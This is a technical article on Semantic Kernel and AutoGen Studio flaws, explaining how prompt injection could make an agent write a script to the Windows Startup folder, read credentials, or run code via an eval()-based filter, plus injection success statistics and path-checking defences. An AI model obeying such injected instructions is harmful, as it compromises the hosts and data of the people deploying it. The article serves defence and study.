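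The in-memory store could keep the lambda syntax without `eval()` by parsing the filter and evaluating the syntax tree itself, with separate code for each node type. At a Compare node, for instance, it would evaluate both sides and compare them, much as Microsoft's translators for database-backed stores already handle each node. If the developers forgot a node type, a filter that used it would cause an error, because no code would exist to handle it. They would still have to write the Attribute case carefully so that it read only declared fields. This approach would take more work than calling `eval()` and would probably run more slowly, but that seems acceptable for a store that Microsoft recommends mainly for prototypes.

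The same design decision comes up in Semantic Kernel's successor, Agent Framework. Microsoft announced in October 2026 that it had "ported" the Python vector-store work to Agent Framework "rather than starting over". Developers who migrate should check how the new in-memory store handles filter strings before they let a model influence one.

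## The file-transfer function that let the model write to the host

The vulnerable search filter ran text from the model as code by mistake, but many agents run a model's code on purpose, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet. Careful developers run that code in a sandbox. The other flaw in Semantic Kernel, CVE-2026-25592, was in a plugin that connects agents to such a sandbox. A misplaced line of C# let the model call one of the plugin's functions, which could save a file anywhere on the host that the agent process could write to.

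### How files get in and out of the sandbox

Suppose a hotel manager asks an agent for a chart of last year's bookings, and the model writes a short Python program to draw it. `SessionsPythonPlugin` sends the program to its cloud sandbox, an Azure Container Apps dynamic session. Microsoft built the service for code that might be malicious, including code from a language model. According to Microsoft's *Serverless code interpreter sessions in Azure Container Apps*, each session is completely isolated by Hyper-V, Microsoft's virtual machine technology.

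The program needs the booking records, which are on the host, and the manager needs the chart, which the program creates in the session. The job takes four steps.

1. The agent's software reads `bookings.csv` from the host's disk and uploads it to the session, which stores it in a directory called `/mnt/data`.
2. The model calls the plugin's code-running function. The plugin sends the Python program to the session, and the service returns whatever the program prints.
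3. While it runs, the program saves `chart.png` in `/mnt/data`.
4. The agent's software downloads `chart.png` and saves it on the host.

The uploads and downloads go through two helper functions, named `UploadFileAsync` and `DownloadFileAsync` in the .NET SDK (the one for C#). Both contact the session over the web, using an access token that the application holds. Code in the session can leave a file only in `/mnt/data`, so software on the host has to fetch the file and determine where to save it.

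Normally the developer chooses the host path. For example, a Microsoft migration guide (2025) shows an upload call with the path `C:\documents\your_file.txt` written directly into the program, so nothing in a conversation can change it.

### The attribute on the download function

In the vulnerable version, the declaration of the download function looked roughly like this.

```csharp
[KernelFunction]
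public async Task DownloadFileAsync(string remoteFileName, string localFilePath)
```

The top line is the attribute that marks a function as one the model can call. Developers usually add a whole plugin to an agent, and the SDK then offers the model every marked function in it. So a developer who added `SessionsPythonPlugin` to let the model run Python also let it download files to the host, even though the developer hadn't written the attribute and may never have seen it.

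Microsoft calls the attribute an accident but doesn't explain how it got there. It would have been easy to overlook. Downloads started by the developer's own code work the same way with or without it, so ordinary tests would have passed. To catch the mistake, someone would have had to check the list of functions that the SDK sent to the model.

That list included the function's `localFilePath` parameter, so the model could supply a value for it. After fetching the file, `DownloadFileAsync` passed this path to `File.WriteAllBytes`, a standard .NET method that creates a file or overwrites an existing one. Semantic Kernel didn't check the path or limit it to a particular directory. Converting argument types didn't restrict the path either, because a path is a plain string.

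An attacker who could inject a prompt could therefore try to choose where the file was written. The attacker could also choose its contents, since the model could first run code in the session to create almost any file. Control over both gives the attacker an arbitrary file write, which can lead to remote code execution if the file is saved where the host will later run it.

The only remaining limit was the agent process's permissions. An agent running under a restricted account might have been able to write only to its own data folder and a few temporary folders, while one running as an administrator could have replaced nearly any file on the machine.

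The sandbox had stricter rules for paths than the host did. Azure rejects any session path that contains "..", the notation for moving up one directory. In May 2025, Microsoft's developers revised the parameters of the transfer functions to describe their purpose better, according to the Microsoft guide. In the upload function, they renamed `remoteFilePath` to `remoteFileName`, so the sandbox end of the transfer became a name, while the host end remained a full path. The developers had looked closely at these parameters nine months before the flaw became public, but they presumably expected programmers to call the functions, and programmers find it convenient to choose any host path.

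That same month, Microsoft's *Semantic Kernel* (2025) announced that the package containing the plugin had moved from "alpha" to "preview", citing its "maturity and readiness for broader use". This probably encouraged some developers to try the plugin in real applications, although "preview" software is still unfinished.

The flaw affected only agents that used this plugin. Kentico, which makes website-management software, had included a vulnerable version of Semantic Kernel in its product Xperience. Kentico's *Security advisory 2026-02-23* (2026) reports that an internal audit found no place where Xperience registered, referenced or invoked the plugin. Kentico therefore gave the flaw a severity score of 0 for its own customers and updated the package as routine maintenance. This seems right, because Semantic Kernel can't offer the model a function from a plugin that no one has added.

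### Two faults in one function

CVE-2026-25592 combined two faults. The SDK exposed the download function to the model, and the function accepted any path on the host. The table shows what each fault would have allowed on its own.

| | Function accepts any host path | Function accepts only permitted directories |
|---|---|---|
| **Model can call it** | An attacker can try to write anywhere the agent process can (the vulnerable version) | An attacker can try to add or replace files in the permitted directories |
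| **Only the developer's code can call it** | Safe unless the developer builds the path from untrusted text | Protected even if the developer passes on an untrusted path (the repaired version) |

Exposing the function to the model might have been reasonable on its own. An agent that draws charts could save them in a reports folder by itself, and the developer would have less code to write. An attacker could still do some damage, such as replacing a genuine report with a false one or filling the disk. If a web server published everything in that folder, an attacker could also use the agent to put a page on the company's website. But the attacker couldn't reach the agent's configuration or the operating system's files.

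The function would have been unremarkable if the missing path check had been its only problem. `File.WriteAllBytes` doesn't restrict where its callers can write either, and few people would call that a flaw in .NET, because the programmer is responsible for the path.

Two other frameworks show this second situation, since both connect agents to the same Azure service. The source code of LangChain, a popular agent framework, contains upload and download helpers that accept any local path and don't check it. However, the class that contains them is a single tool, and the only thing the model can do with that tool is submit Python code to run. LlamaIndex's *Azure code interpreter* documents a similar tool from another framework, with similar unchecked helpers. Near the top of the class, LlamaIndex's developers list the functions that the model may call:

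```python
spec_functions = ["code_interpreter", "list_files"]
```

This short allowlist makes an accident like Microsoft's less likely. One line lists every function the model can call, and a new function stays private until someone adds its name. Semantic Kernel's functions are also private by default, but each exposed function has its own marking above it. A reviewer has to read the whole file to find them all, and a developer who copies a marked function to start a new one also copies the marking.

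A helper that the model can't call directly can still become unsafe if an application developer exposes it. For example, a developer might write an agent-callable "save the chart" function that takes a path from the model and passes it to LangChain's download helper. The helper would then write wherever the model chose, as in Semantic Kernel. A comment in LlamaIndex's download helper refers to "the file path LLM provides", so its developers apparently expected a model to sometimes supply at least the sandbox path.

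The official records describe only one of the two faults, the missing path check. NIST's *CVE-2026-25592 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists the flaw as path traversal, a category GitHub assigned. The category fits loosely, because `DownloadFileAsync` had no intended folder for an attacker to escape from, and the attacker could give a full path. It also leaves out the function's exposure to the model, which Microsoft treats as the root cause. A developer who relied on the category might add a path check and still leave the model with a function it was never supposed to have.

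### Reading files from the host

The upload function had a similar fault. It accepted any path on the host, read the file there and sent it to the session. Microsoft found this fault in both the Python and .NET SDKs. It says an attacker could have taken data such as credentials and SSH keys (files that let their holder log in to other machines).

After a file is copied into the sandbox, the model can run Python there to print its contents, and the plugin returns the printed output to the chat. An attacker who is chatting with the agent could therefore steal the file in two function calls. An attacker who hid instructions in a document would also need a way to get the contents out, such as a function the agent can call to send email, or a session that allows outgoing connections. Azure's limit of 128 MB per upload does little to prevent this, because keys and passwords usually take up a few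 kilobytes.

For some agents, the ability to read files may have been more dangerous than the ability to write them. Agent processes often have access to secrets, since they need keys to contact the model's provider and the company's databases. An attacker who steals a key can use it at once, and it may open systems the agent never uses. A written file does nothing until a program opens or runs it, and a restricted account may have nowhere useful to put it.

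The read fault received much less attention. Microsoft's researchers describe it in a short note. The title of GitHub's public advisory, *GHSA-2WW3-72RP-WPP4* (2026), mentions only a file write in the .NET SDK, and the description doesn't mention reading files. The evidence of the read fault is that the advisory's data lists the Python package as affected and the advisory links to a code change called "Add file upload security controls to SessionsPythonPlugin". A Python developer who read only the title could easily have concluded that the advisory didn't apply to them.

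The sources disagree about which functions the model could call in Python. Miggo says an AI agent can invoke the upload and download functions in both SDKs. Microsoft reports the accidental attribute only for the .NET download function. Microsoft's account of the download functions is more likely to be correct, because its developers maintain the code and the advisory's title also limits the file write to .NET. The two accounts effectively agree about uploads, since a prompt injection could hardly have misused the upload functions unless the model could call them.

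### The repair

Microsoft removed the `[KernelFunction]` attribute from `DownloadFileAsync`. Semantic Kernel uses this attribute to choose which methods of a class become plugin functions (Microsoft, 2024), so the method is no longer in the plugin. This makes it "invisible to the AI model", in Microsoft's words, and also prevents the model from running it. If an injected prompt gave the model the function's old name, the model could still request it, but the SDK would have no function by that name to run.

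Removing the line stopped the model from writing to the host through this function, whatever path an attacker chose. A developer whose agent relied on the function to save its own files now has to write an agent-callable replacement, and could repeat the original mistake by letting the model choose the path.

The developers therefore added a path check as well, in a method called `ValidateLocalPathForDownload`. It first turns the path into a canonical path, the absolute form that remains after resolving relative parts such as "..". It then compares the result with an allowlist of directories. If a developer permits only `C:\reports`, the check treats these two requests differently:

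| Requested path | Canonical path | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `C:\reports\chart.png` | `C:\reports\chart.png` | accepted |
| `C:\reports\..\agent\settings.json` | `C:\agent\settings.json` | rejected |

Both requested paths begin with `C:\reports`, so a check that compared the text without resolving it would have accepted both.

According to Miggo, the .NET version resolves paths with `Path.GetFullPath` and the Python version uses `os.path.realpath`. `os.path.realpath` follows symbolic links, which are entries in a folder that point to a file or folder somewhere else, while `Path.GetFullPath` only cleans up the text of the path. If the reports folder contained a link to the agent's settings folder, the .NET check could accept a path that went through the link. The difference is small in practice because the transfer functions can't create links, so an attacker would need an existing link or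 another way to make one.

Miggo also names three settings that came with the repair:

| Setting | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `EnableDangerousFileUploads` | The developer must set it to true before the plugin will upload files |
| `AllowedUploadDirectories` | Lists the host directories from which the plugin may read files |
| `AllowedDownloadDirectories` | Lists the host directories to which the plugin may write files |

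These names follow the conventions of C#. Python settings normally use lower case and underscores, so a Python developer should expect different spellings.

The published descriptions are unclear about the defaults. Microsoft writes that "opt-in protections" now apply to uploads, which could mean that uploads remain unprotected until the developer turns the protections on. Miggo calls the new controls "disabled by default", but then explains that the developer has to enable file operations and list the permitted directories. On that reading, uploads themselves are off by default, which is much safer.

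Miggo's explanation is probably right about uploads, because the name `EnableDangerousFileUploads` suggests that the setting allows uploads rather than restricting them. Microsoft also says that after the updates the model can no longer trigger "these functions" on its own, which would be untrue of uploads if they still worked without any configuration. The default for downloads is less certain, because they have no comparable switch and an empty list of directories could mean either "nowhere" or "anywhere". A developer can check both defaults by upgrading, leaving the settings alone and trying one transfer in each direction, both of which should fail.

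If they do fail, the upgrade will also have broken some harmless programs. An application that has always saved its charts in `C:\reports` would get an error until its developer added that folder to the list. That disruption is justified for uploads, because the model may still be able to call the upload function once a developer has enabled it. Microsoft reports removing the attribute only from the download function, and there is a good reason to keep it on the upload function, since an agent that analyses files has to get them into the sandbox. The list of directories is then the main protection for the host's other files. A developer who listed an entire drive to stop the errors would bring back the read fault.

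### What the sandbox could and couldn't contain

The file reached the host because a function on the host fetched it. No code broke out of the sandbox, so stronger isolation around the session would have made no difference. Microsoft points out that an attacker did not need an exploit against the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart.

Microsoft's documentation for the sandbox says that isolated sessions ensure that "your applications and data remain protected". This fairly describes what happens to code inside a session, but a developer could easily have read it as covering the plugin's file transfers too.

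The sandbox was still useful because it kept the model's Python off the host, where an attacker could have used the code-running function to read or write files directly. An attacker needed a transfer function as well, so Microsoft could block file writes by removing one line.

A useful sandbox needs some functions that cross its boundary, because a chart is no use if it never leaves the session. The risk depends on what the host does with the data that crosses. When the plugin runs a program, it sends code into the sandbox and gets printed text back. The host only passes this text to the model, so the text can't change a file by itself.

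Data in the sandbox can still mislead the model, though. Someone making a booking could enter an instruction to the model in the "special requests" field. When the manager's agent uploads the bookings and the Python program prints a few rows to check their format, the instruction enters the chat history. With the vulnerable plugin, the instruction could have asked for a download to a particular place on the host. Although the data stayed inside the sandbox, it could still affect the host because the model read the program's output and could call a function outside the sandbox.

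A file transfer needs more care than printed text because it makes the host read or change its own disk. The function can let the developer decide whether that happens. For example, the download helpers in LangChain and LlamaIndex return the file's contents in memory if the caller gives no local path, so the application can show a chart to the user without saving it.

LlamaIndex can also save charts automatically in a folder the developer chooses when setting up the tool. Whenever the model's code produces an image, LlamaIndex saves it there under a name made from the session identifier, the time and the image format. Because the model has no argument for the file's location, an injected prompt can spoil the chart but can't control where on the host it is saved.

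## How these flaws combine into control of a machine

To get remote code execution, an attacker had to use the exposed download function to save a malicious script where some program would load or run it. A script saved in an ordinary documents folder might never run.

### From the sandbox to the host

Microsoft's researchers describe a three-step attack that uses the Windows Startup folder. Windows runs whatever is in this folder when the user signs in, and many chat programs and backup tools use it to start automatically.

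1. An injected prompt gets the agent to run code in the Azure sandbox, and the code creates a malicious script there. The script can't affect the host yet.
2. A second injected instruction gets the model to call `DownloadFileAsync` with the Startup folder as the destination, which puts the script on the host.
3. The script runs the next time someone signs in.

Microsoft says a single prompt is enough for all of this, so both instructions can arrive together in one chat message or one hidden passage of a document. A model that follows one will probably follow the other.

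Microsoft calls the result "full host compromise", but how much the attacker controls depends on who signs in, because the script runs with that person's permissions. On a developer's laptop, those permissions usually cover source code, saved passwords and logins to company systems, even without administrator rights. A server may go for weeks without anyone signing in, so an attacker would need another way to run the file.

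The Startup folder is one of several kinds of target, which differ in how and when the host uses the file.

| Kind of target | How the host uses the file | When |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up location | The operating system runs it | At the next sign-in or restart |
| Configuration file | An application reads its settings from it, sometimes including which programs to start | When the application next loads its settings |
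| Application source | An application loads it as part of its own code | At the application's next start, or at the next request in some web applications |

Configuration and source files are harder to attack blindly because the download function replaced the whole file. An attacker who didn't know the old contents would probably break the application and alert its owner. But the flaw in the upload function let the agent copy the existing file into the sandbox first, where the model's Python code could change just a single line.

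An attacker could also gain control just by reading files, since a stolen SSH key might let them run commands on another server. The read fault was therefore dangerous in the Python SDK too.

### Immediate and delayed execution

The search-filter flaw needs no sandbox, file or sign-in. The in-memory store passes the filter to `eval()`, so injected code runs on the host during the search. The two flaws were in different SDKs (the filter in Python and the download function in .NET), so a typical agent would have had at most one of them. An attacker who exploited the filter wouldn't have needed the download function, since code running in the agent process can already write files.

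The delay in the file-writing attack gives a defender some time to find the script and delete it. But upgrading Semantic Kernel after the script has been saved does not remove it. If an attacker saves a script in the Startup folder on Monday and the developer installs the repaired version on Tuesday, the script still runs at Wednesday's sign-in and at every later one until someone removes it.

### AutoJack

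In June 2026, Microsoft described a chain of flaws called AutoJack in another Microsoft product, AutoGen Studio. This is a prototyping tool for AutoGen, Microsoft Research's framework for building systems of several agents, and it runs on the developer's own machine. It can connect agents to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for offering tools to agents. The programs that provide these tools, called MCP servers, often run locally, so AutoGen Studio needs a way to start them. A development build had a local web address that accepted a command and ran it.

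Microsoft's researchers built a small agent that summarises web pages, ran it on the same machine as AutoGen Studio, and gave it the address of a malicious page. When the agent's browser opened the page, JavaScript in the page connected to AutoGen Studio and sent a command. Within seconds, AutoGen Studio started Calculator on the desktop, so the attack didn't need to break out of the browser.

The attack depended on three weaknesses: AutoGen Studio trusted local connections, skipped the login check for MCP, and took the command from the request.

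AutoGen Studio trusted local connections as part of a common defence. When a web page opens a WebSocket (a two-way connection to a server), the browser sends an `Origin` header with the address of the page's site. AutoGen Studio accepted the connection only if that address was local. According to Microsoft, this stops a malicious site in a person's browser but fails when an agent runs on the same machine, because anything the agent loads "inherits the localhost identity" (localhost is a computer's name for itself).

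That explanation seems incomplete. An automated browser normally sends a page's real address too, so a page from the open internet should fail the check in either browser. Microsoft ran its demonstration on a single workstation and may have served the malicious page from there, which would have let it pass. Microsoft also mentions agents that can run code, and the argument is stronger for them because a script outside a browser can put any address in the header.

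AutoGen Studio lets developers require a login through GitHub, Microsoft or Firebase. The code that enforces this skipped MCP addresses because it couldn't handle WebSockets in the same way as ordinary requests. AutoGen's developers intended the MCP code to check logins itself, but it never did. A developer who turned on logins would therefore have protected the rest of the application but left the MCP address open.

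The MCP code read the command and its arguments from the request's URL and ran them unchanged. The command was meant to start an MCP server, but the code never checked that it did, so it would also start Calculator or a command shell.

AutoGen's developers repaired the login check and the handling of commands. MCP addresses now go through the normal login. The command has to arrive in a separate request, and AutoGen Studio stores it under a random session identifier that can be used only once. A WebSocket connection can supply only the identifier, and AutoGen Studio rejects any it doesn't recognise. If the developer has left logins turned off, the protection depends on whether an attacker can make the separate request. A browser's restrictions on requests to other sites would probably hinder that request, but they don't apply to an agent that can run code.

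Few people ever had the vulnerable code. The Hacker News (2026) found it in two pre-releases of AutoGen Studio on the Python Package Index (PyPI), 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, but not in the stable release, 0.4.2.2. Microsoft says the code "was never included" in a PyPI release, which is true only of the stable one. A normal installation ignores pre-releases, so the people exposed were those who had asked for one by name or enabled pre-releases, and those who had built AutoGen Studio from its GitHub source code before the repair. Both pre-releases were still available when the article was published, and PyPI had no repaired version to replace them. Microsoft reported no real attacks.

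### Breaking the chains

An attacker needs every step in a chain to work, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking one step that has no substitute. The table shows what each control would do on its own.

| Chain | Link | Control | Effect of this control alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox to host | The model can call the download function | Remove its `KernelFunction` attribute | Breaks the chain |
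| Sandbox to host | The function writes to any path | Permit only chosen directories | Breaks the chain if no program runs files from those directories |
| Sandbox to host | Windows runs the script at sign-in | Deny the agent's account access to Startup folders | Stops this version, but leaves other targets |
| Search filter | The city becomes part of the filter's code | Pass the city as data | Breaks the chain |
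| Search filter | `eval()` runs code that no search needs | Permit only approved kinds of code | Breaks the chain if the allowlist has no gaps |
| AutoJack | The agent's browser can reach AutoGen Studio | Run them on separate machines or in separate containers | Breaks the chain |
| AutoJack | MCP addresses skip the login check | Require a login | Breaks the chain |
| AutoJack | The request supplies the command | Keep the command on the server | Breaks the chain if a page can't store its own command there |

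Removing the attribute is the best single fix for the file-writing attack. A defender who protected only the Startup folder would still have to identify every other risky location on the host, as with a blocklist.

Microsoft also recommends an allowlist of the programs that can run as MCP servers, though it doesn't list one among the changes to AutoGen Studio. Such a list would block Calculator, but a determined attacker might get around it. Many MCP servers are scripts run through a general-purpose program such as Python, so the list would probably have to include Python. An attacker who controls the arguments can make Python do almost anything, so the list would have to cover the arguments too.

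Microsoft also recommends running AutoGen Studio under an account with few permissions. This does not block any step of the attack, so an attacker could still run a program, but the program would have access to less.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

The file-writing attack and the attack on the hotel agent both need the model to follow an attacker's instructions. A model that resists prompt injection makes each attempt less likely to succeed, but an attacker who can keep trying may still get through. If an injection succeeds 2% of the time and attempts are independent, the probability that 200 attempts all fail is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%.

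```text
chance of at least one success = 1 - 0.98^200 = 0.98
```

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. These attempts needn't take much effort. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an attacker who sends the same email to a thousand inboxes and waits for agents to summarise it. At 2%, about 20 of those agents would follow the instructions in the email.

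The assumed 2% is close to some measured rates. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised an earlier Anthropic system card, reports attack success rates of 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8 in coding tasks and 0.41% against Claude Fable 5. The attacker adapted its attacks and had 200 attempts at each scenario. If 0.41% is the rate for one attempt, the chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is 56%.

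But real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports measurements by Gray Swan, a security company, of how the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 rose with repeated attempts. VentureBeat gives similar figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, when it operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards. The last column below shows the success rate expected from the single-attempt rate if attempts were independent.

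| Model | Attempts | Measured success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4.7% | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 17.8% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |

The gap probably exists because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that half of all scenarios are impossible to attack and the other half have a 4% success rate per attempt. The average for one attempt is still 2%, but 200 attempts now succeed in only about half of the scenarios. An attacker who keeps trying will almost certainly succeed in the vulnerable half, and developers can't tell from a published average which half their agent is in.

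The setting makes a large difference. Opus 4.6 usually failed to resist attacks in a graphical interface but withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. Safeguards around the model also help, by varying amounts. They reduced the 78.6% in the table to 57.1%. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a browser against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment, improved safeguards reduced the share of successful attacks from 8.0% for the model alone to 1.4%.

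Newer models resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, Anthropic's July 2026 model. In Anthropic's own browser tests, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. VentureBeat reported a browser success rate of about 31% for Opus 4.8 before safeguards, so the two browser figures aren't directly comparable. In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 matched or improved on Fable 5 in each of its injection tests.

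Finding no successful attacks in 129 scenarios is encouraging but doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If attackers could succeed in 2.3% of similar scenarios, a random sample of that size would contain no successes about one time in twenty. The result also depends on which attacks were tested. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a security company's benchmark from November 2026, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. It tests models on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and running code is one of the attackers' goals.

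Even Anthropic, which reports some of the lowest rates, uses other defences alongside its models. Many of its products scan tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In its coding agent, a separate classifier can also block dangerous tool calls. The classifier could help against an attack like the one on the Startup folder, because a request to save a script there looks suspicious regardless of what led the model to make it.

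A resistant model is still useful because it defeats most careless attacks and forces a persistent attacker to try more times, which gives the defender more chances to notice. It also reduces the risk in the weeks between when a flaw is announced and when the software is upgraded. But SDK developers can't count on this benefit, because application developers choose the model. Microsoft illustrated the hotel attack with a locally run model, and many developers choose small or cheap models that may resist injection less well than the ones in these tests.

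The published rates are also of little use for judging attacks typed directly into the chat, like the one Microsoft's researchers used on the hotel agent. Gray Swan's benchmark covers indirect injection, where the model can learn to ignore instructions in a web page or an email. In a direct injection, they come from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey.

Resistance to injection may make no difference in AutoJack. If a user asks for a summary of a malicious page, the agent does nothing wrong by opening it, and the page's JavaScript runs in the browser without the model deciding anything. Microsoft acknowledges that Prompt Shields, its service for detecting injected prompts, may catch hidden text that sends an agent to a malicious page but doesn't intercept the JavaScript that runs once the page is open.

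## Allowlists and argument checks that an application can add

Developers can't always upgrade an SDK on the day a fix comes out. They may have to test the new version first, or wait for a vendor to update a product that includes the SDK. The advisories for the two Semantic Kernel flaws therefore each gave a workaround that reduces the risk for developers who haven't upgraded.

For the file-transfer flaw, GitHub suggested a function invocation filter, a hook that runs the application's own code around each function call. The filter should check the `localFilePath` argument of any call to `DownloadFileAsync` or `UploadFileAsync` against an allowlist. For the search flaw, GitHub's *GHSA-XJW9-4GW8-4RQX* (2026) only advises against using `InMemoryVectorStore` in production.

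Avoiding the in-memory store removes the `eval()` sink, because the database-backed stores translate a filter into a query and never run it as Python. It also means running a database, which the developer of a small production application may have chosen the in-memory store to avoid. The advice doesn't cover development machines either. A developer who tests the hotel agent on a laptop, using listings copied from the web, runs the same `eval()` on the machine that holds their saved passwords and source code.

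The workaround for the file-transfer flaw leaves the sink in place, so its effectiveness depends on how well the developer writes the check. Comparing a path with an allowlist is easy to get wrong, and GitHub's advisory doesn't explain how to do it.

### Where the hook sits

Function invocation filters are unrelated to vector-store filters, despite the name. They were available long before the flaws became public. Microsoft's *Announcing the GA Release of Filters for .NET and Python* (2024) mentioned that they could help with "potentially malicious prompts or arguments".

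The hook runs after the model has requested a function and before the function starts. According to Microsoft's *What are Filters?*, Semantic Kernel gives the hook a callback named `next` and a context object containing the function's details and arguments. Calling `next` passes the request to the next filter, or to the function if no filters remain. If the hook never calls `next`, the function doesn't run.

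In Python, a hook for the plugin's transfer functions could look like this. (`local_file_path` is the Python spelling of `localFilePath`.)

```python
@kernel.filter("function_invocation")
async def guard_paths(context, next):
    if "local_file_path" in context.arguments:
        requested = context.arguments["local_file_path"]
        context.arguments["local_file_path"] = checked_path(requested)
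    await next(context)
```

The developer writes `checked_path`, which returns a safe path or raises an error. An error ends the hook before its last line, so the transfer never starts.

Semantic Kernel may then report the error to the model, which can try another path. A related hook, the auto function invocation filter, can prevent further attempts by ending the loop of function calls. It also has access to the chat history and the number of rounds so far. Ending the loop gives an attacker fewer attempts, but it also interrupts a user whose agent has only misspelt a folder name.

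The sketch looks for an argument by name, so it would miss a function whose path argument is named `destination`. A stricter hook would keep a table of the functions the model may call, with a check for each, and refuse any function not in the table. This would have blocked the accidentally exposed download function even if the developer didn't know it existed, because nobody would have added it to the table.

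Hooks don't cover every function call. They belong to the `Kernel` object, which holds an agent's plugins and services. Microsoft warns that an application using a chat service directly must pass this object along, or its filters won't run. The hook also doesn't run if the application's own code calls `DownloadFileAsync` as an ordinary method, because Semantic Kernel isn't invoking the function.

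The order of hooks can matter too, because a hook that runs after the path check could change the path. Semantic Kernel runs hooks in the order the developer adds them, so the path check should come last, just before the function. In C#, developers often register hooks through dependency injection, where a framework assembles the program's parts, but Microsoft doesn't guarantee their order then. It recommends adding hooks directly to the `Kernel` object when order matters.

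### Checking a file path

Suppose that an agent on a Linux server may write files only in `/srv/agent/out`. A sound check has five steps.

1. Require the expected type. A path should be text, and the check should refuse anything else.
2. Resolve the text to a canonical path.
3. Follow any symbolic links in the path, so that the result is the file's real location.
4. Compare the result with the permitted directory, one folder name at a time.
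5. Write to the path that passed the check, and discard the text the model sent.

Python's `pathlib` module does most of this work.

```python
from pathlib import Path

ALLOWED = Path("/srv/agent/out").resolve()

def checked_path(value):
    if not isinstance(value, str):
        raise ValueError("The path must be text")
    path = (ALLOWED / value).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(ALLOWED):
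        raise ValueError("The path is outside the permitted directory")
    return str(path)
```

`ALLOWED / value` puts a plain name such as `chart.png` in the permitted directory. If the model sends an absolute path, Python ignores `ALLOWED` and uses only that path, which the comparison accepts or rejects. `resolve()` performs steps 2 and 3. A secure-coding guide by dipsylala recommends the same combination but uses `relative_to()`, which raises an error where `is_relative_to()` returns false.

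The table compares this check with a bare prefix test, which only asks whether the canonical path begins with the text `/srv/agent/out`.

| Requested path | Canonical path | Bare prefix test | Folder-by-folder comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/srv/agent/out/chart.png` | `/srv/agent/out/chart.png` | accepts | accepts |
| `/srv/agent/out/../../app/config` | `/srv/app/config` | refuses | refuses |
| `/srv/agent/output-old/x` | `/srv/agent/output-old/x` | accepts | refuses |

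In the second row, the first ".." moves up from `/srv/agent/out` to `/srv/agent`, and the second moves to `/srv`. Adding `app/config` gives `/srv/app/config`, which is outside the permitted directory, and both tests reject it.

The path in the third row contains nothing suspicious, and resolving it doesn't change it, but it belongs to a different folder whose name starts with the same letters as the permitted one. The bare prefix test accepts the path because the first 14 characters match. A comparison of folder names rejects it because `output-old` is not the same name as `out`. In a language without a function like `is_relative_to()`, the developer can get the same result by adding a slash to the end of the permitted directory before comparing the text.

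This mistake is common enough that the MCP Security Standard's *MCP-FS-01*, a rule for programs that offer file tools to agents, lists "naive prefix validation" as a way for attackers to escape a directory. The rule requires developers to show a test in which their code rejects such attempts. The last two rows of the table would be good test cases.

Microsoft's security guide for Agent Framework recommends resolving the path and checking that it falls within an allowed directory. It advises against searching the path for ".." and rejecting any match, which would be a small blocklist. An attacker doesn't need ".." when the function accepts absolute paths, as the vulnerable download function did. The search would also reject a harmless file named `chart..png`.

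Unlike Python's `resolve()`, .NET's `Path.GetFullPath` doesn't follow symbolic links, so the third step needs extra work in C#. For instance, a developer can refuse any path that goes through a link.

The fifth step, passing the resolved path to the function, prevents the check and the function from interpreting the same path differently. On Windows, `C:\Projects\a.txt` is an absolute path, but `C:Projects\a.txt`, without the first backslash, is relative to the current directory of drive C. Microsoft calls confusion between these forms a common source of bugs. If the check and the function interpreted the second path from different current directories, the check could approve one file while the function wrote another. A comment in Docs.rs' *fs_guard.rs*, source code from a Rust plugin system, describes the aim as making the checked path "identical to the *acted-upon* path".

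Another program could still replace a folder with a link after the check but before the write, though an attacker would need a way to create links in the permitted directory at the right moment. If other programs or users can write there, the function should also have the operating system refuse links when it opens the file.

The check doesn't protect files already in the permitted directory. To avoid overwriting them, a Python function can open the file in mode `"x"`, which fails if the file exists.

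Many functions, like LlamaIndex's automatic saving of charts, don't need a path from the model. For functions that read files, dipsylala suggests an indirect reference map, a table that matches random identifiers with files. The application gives the model a list of files with their identifiers, and the function looks up whichever identifier the model returns. An attacker could still make the model pick the wrong file from the list, but couldn't reach `/etc/passwd`, because that file has no identifier.

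### Known values for a search argument

GitHub suggested a hook only for the file-writing flaw, but a hook would also have protected the hotel agent. A hotel company knows which cities it serves, so the application can reject any other city.

```python
CITIES = {"Paris", "Lyon", "L'Aquila"}

def checked_city(value):
    if not isinstance(value, str) or value not in CITIES:
        raise ValueError("Unknown city")
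    return value
```

A hook that called `checked_city` would reject a malicious value before Semantic Kernel's default filter function could insert it into a lambda. The allowlist accepts L'Aquila, which a blocklist that banned apostrophes would reject. In the vulnerable version, a search for L'Aquila would still cause a syntax error, because the allowlist blocks malicious values but doesn't fix the faulty template.

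The allowlist has to come from a source that attackers can't write to, such as a fixed list of places. If the application instead collects the cities from its hotel records each time it starts, and hotel owners can type any city into their own listings, one of them could enter code as the city and the application would add it to the allowlist.

Exact matching also makes the agent stricter about spelling. For example, a request for "Florence" won't match if the list says "Firenze". The developer can help by listing the permitted values in the parameter's description, which the SDK sends to the model. The description only guides the model, so the code still has to check the value it returns.

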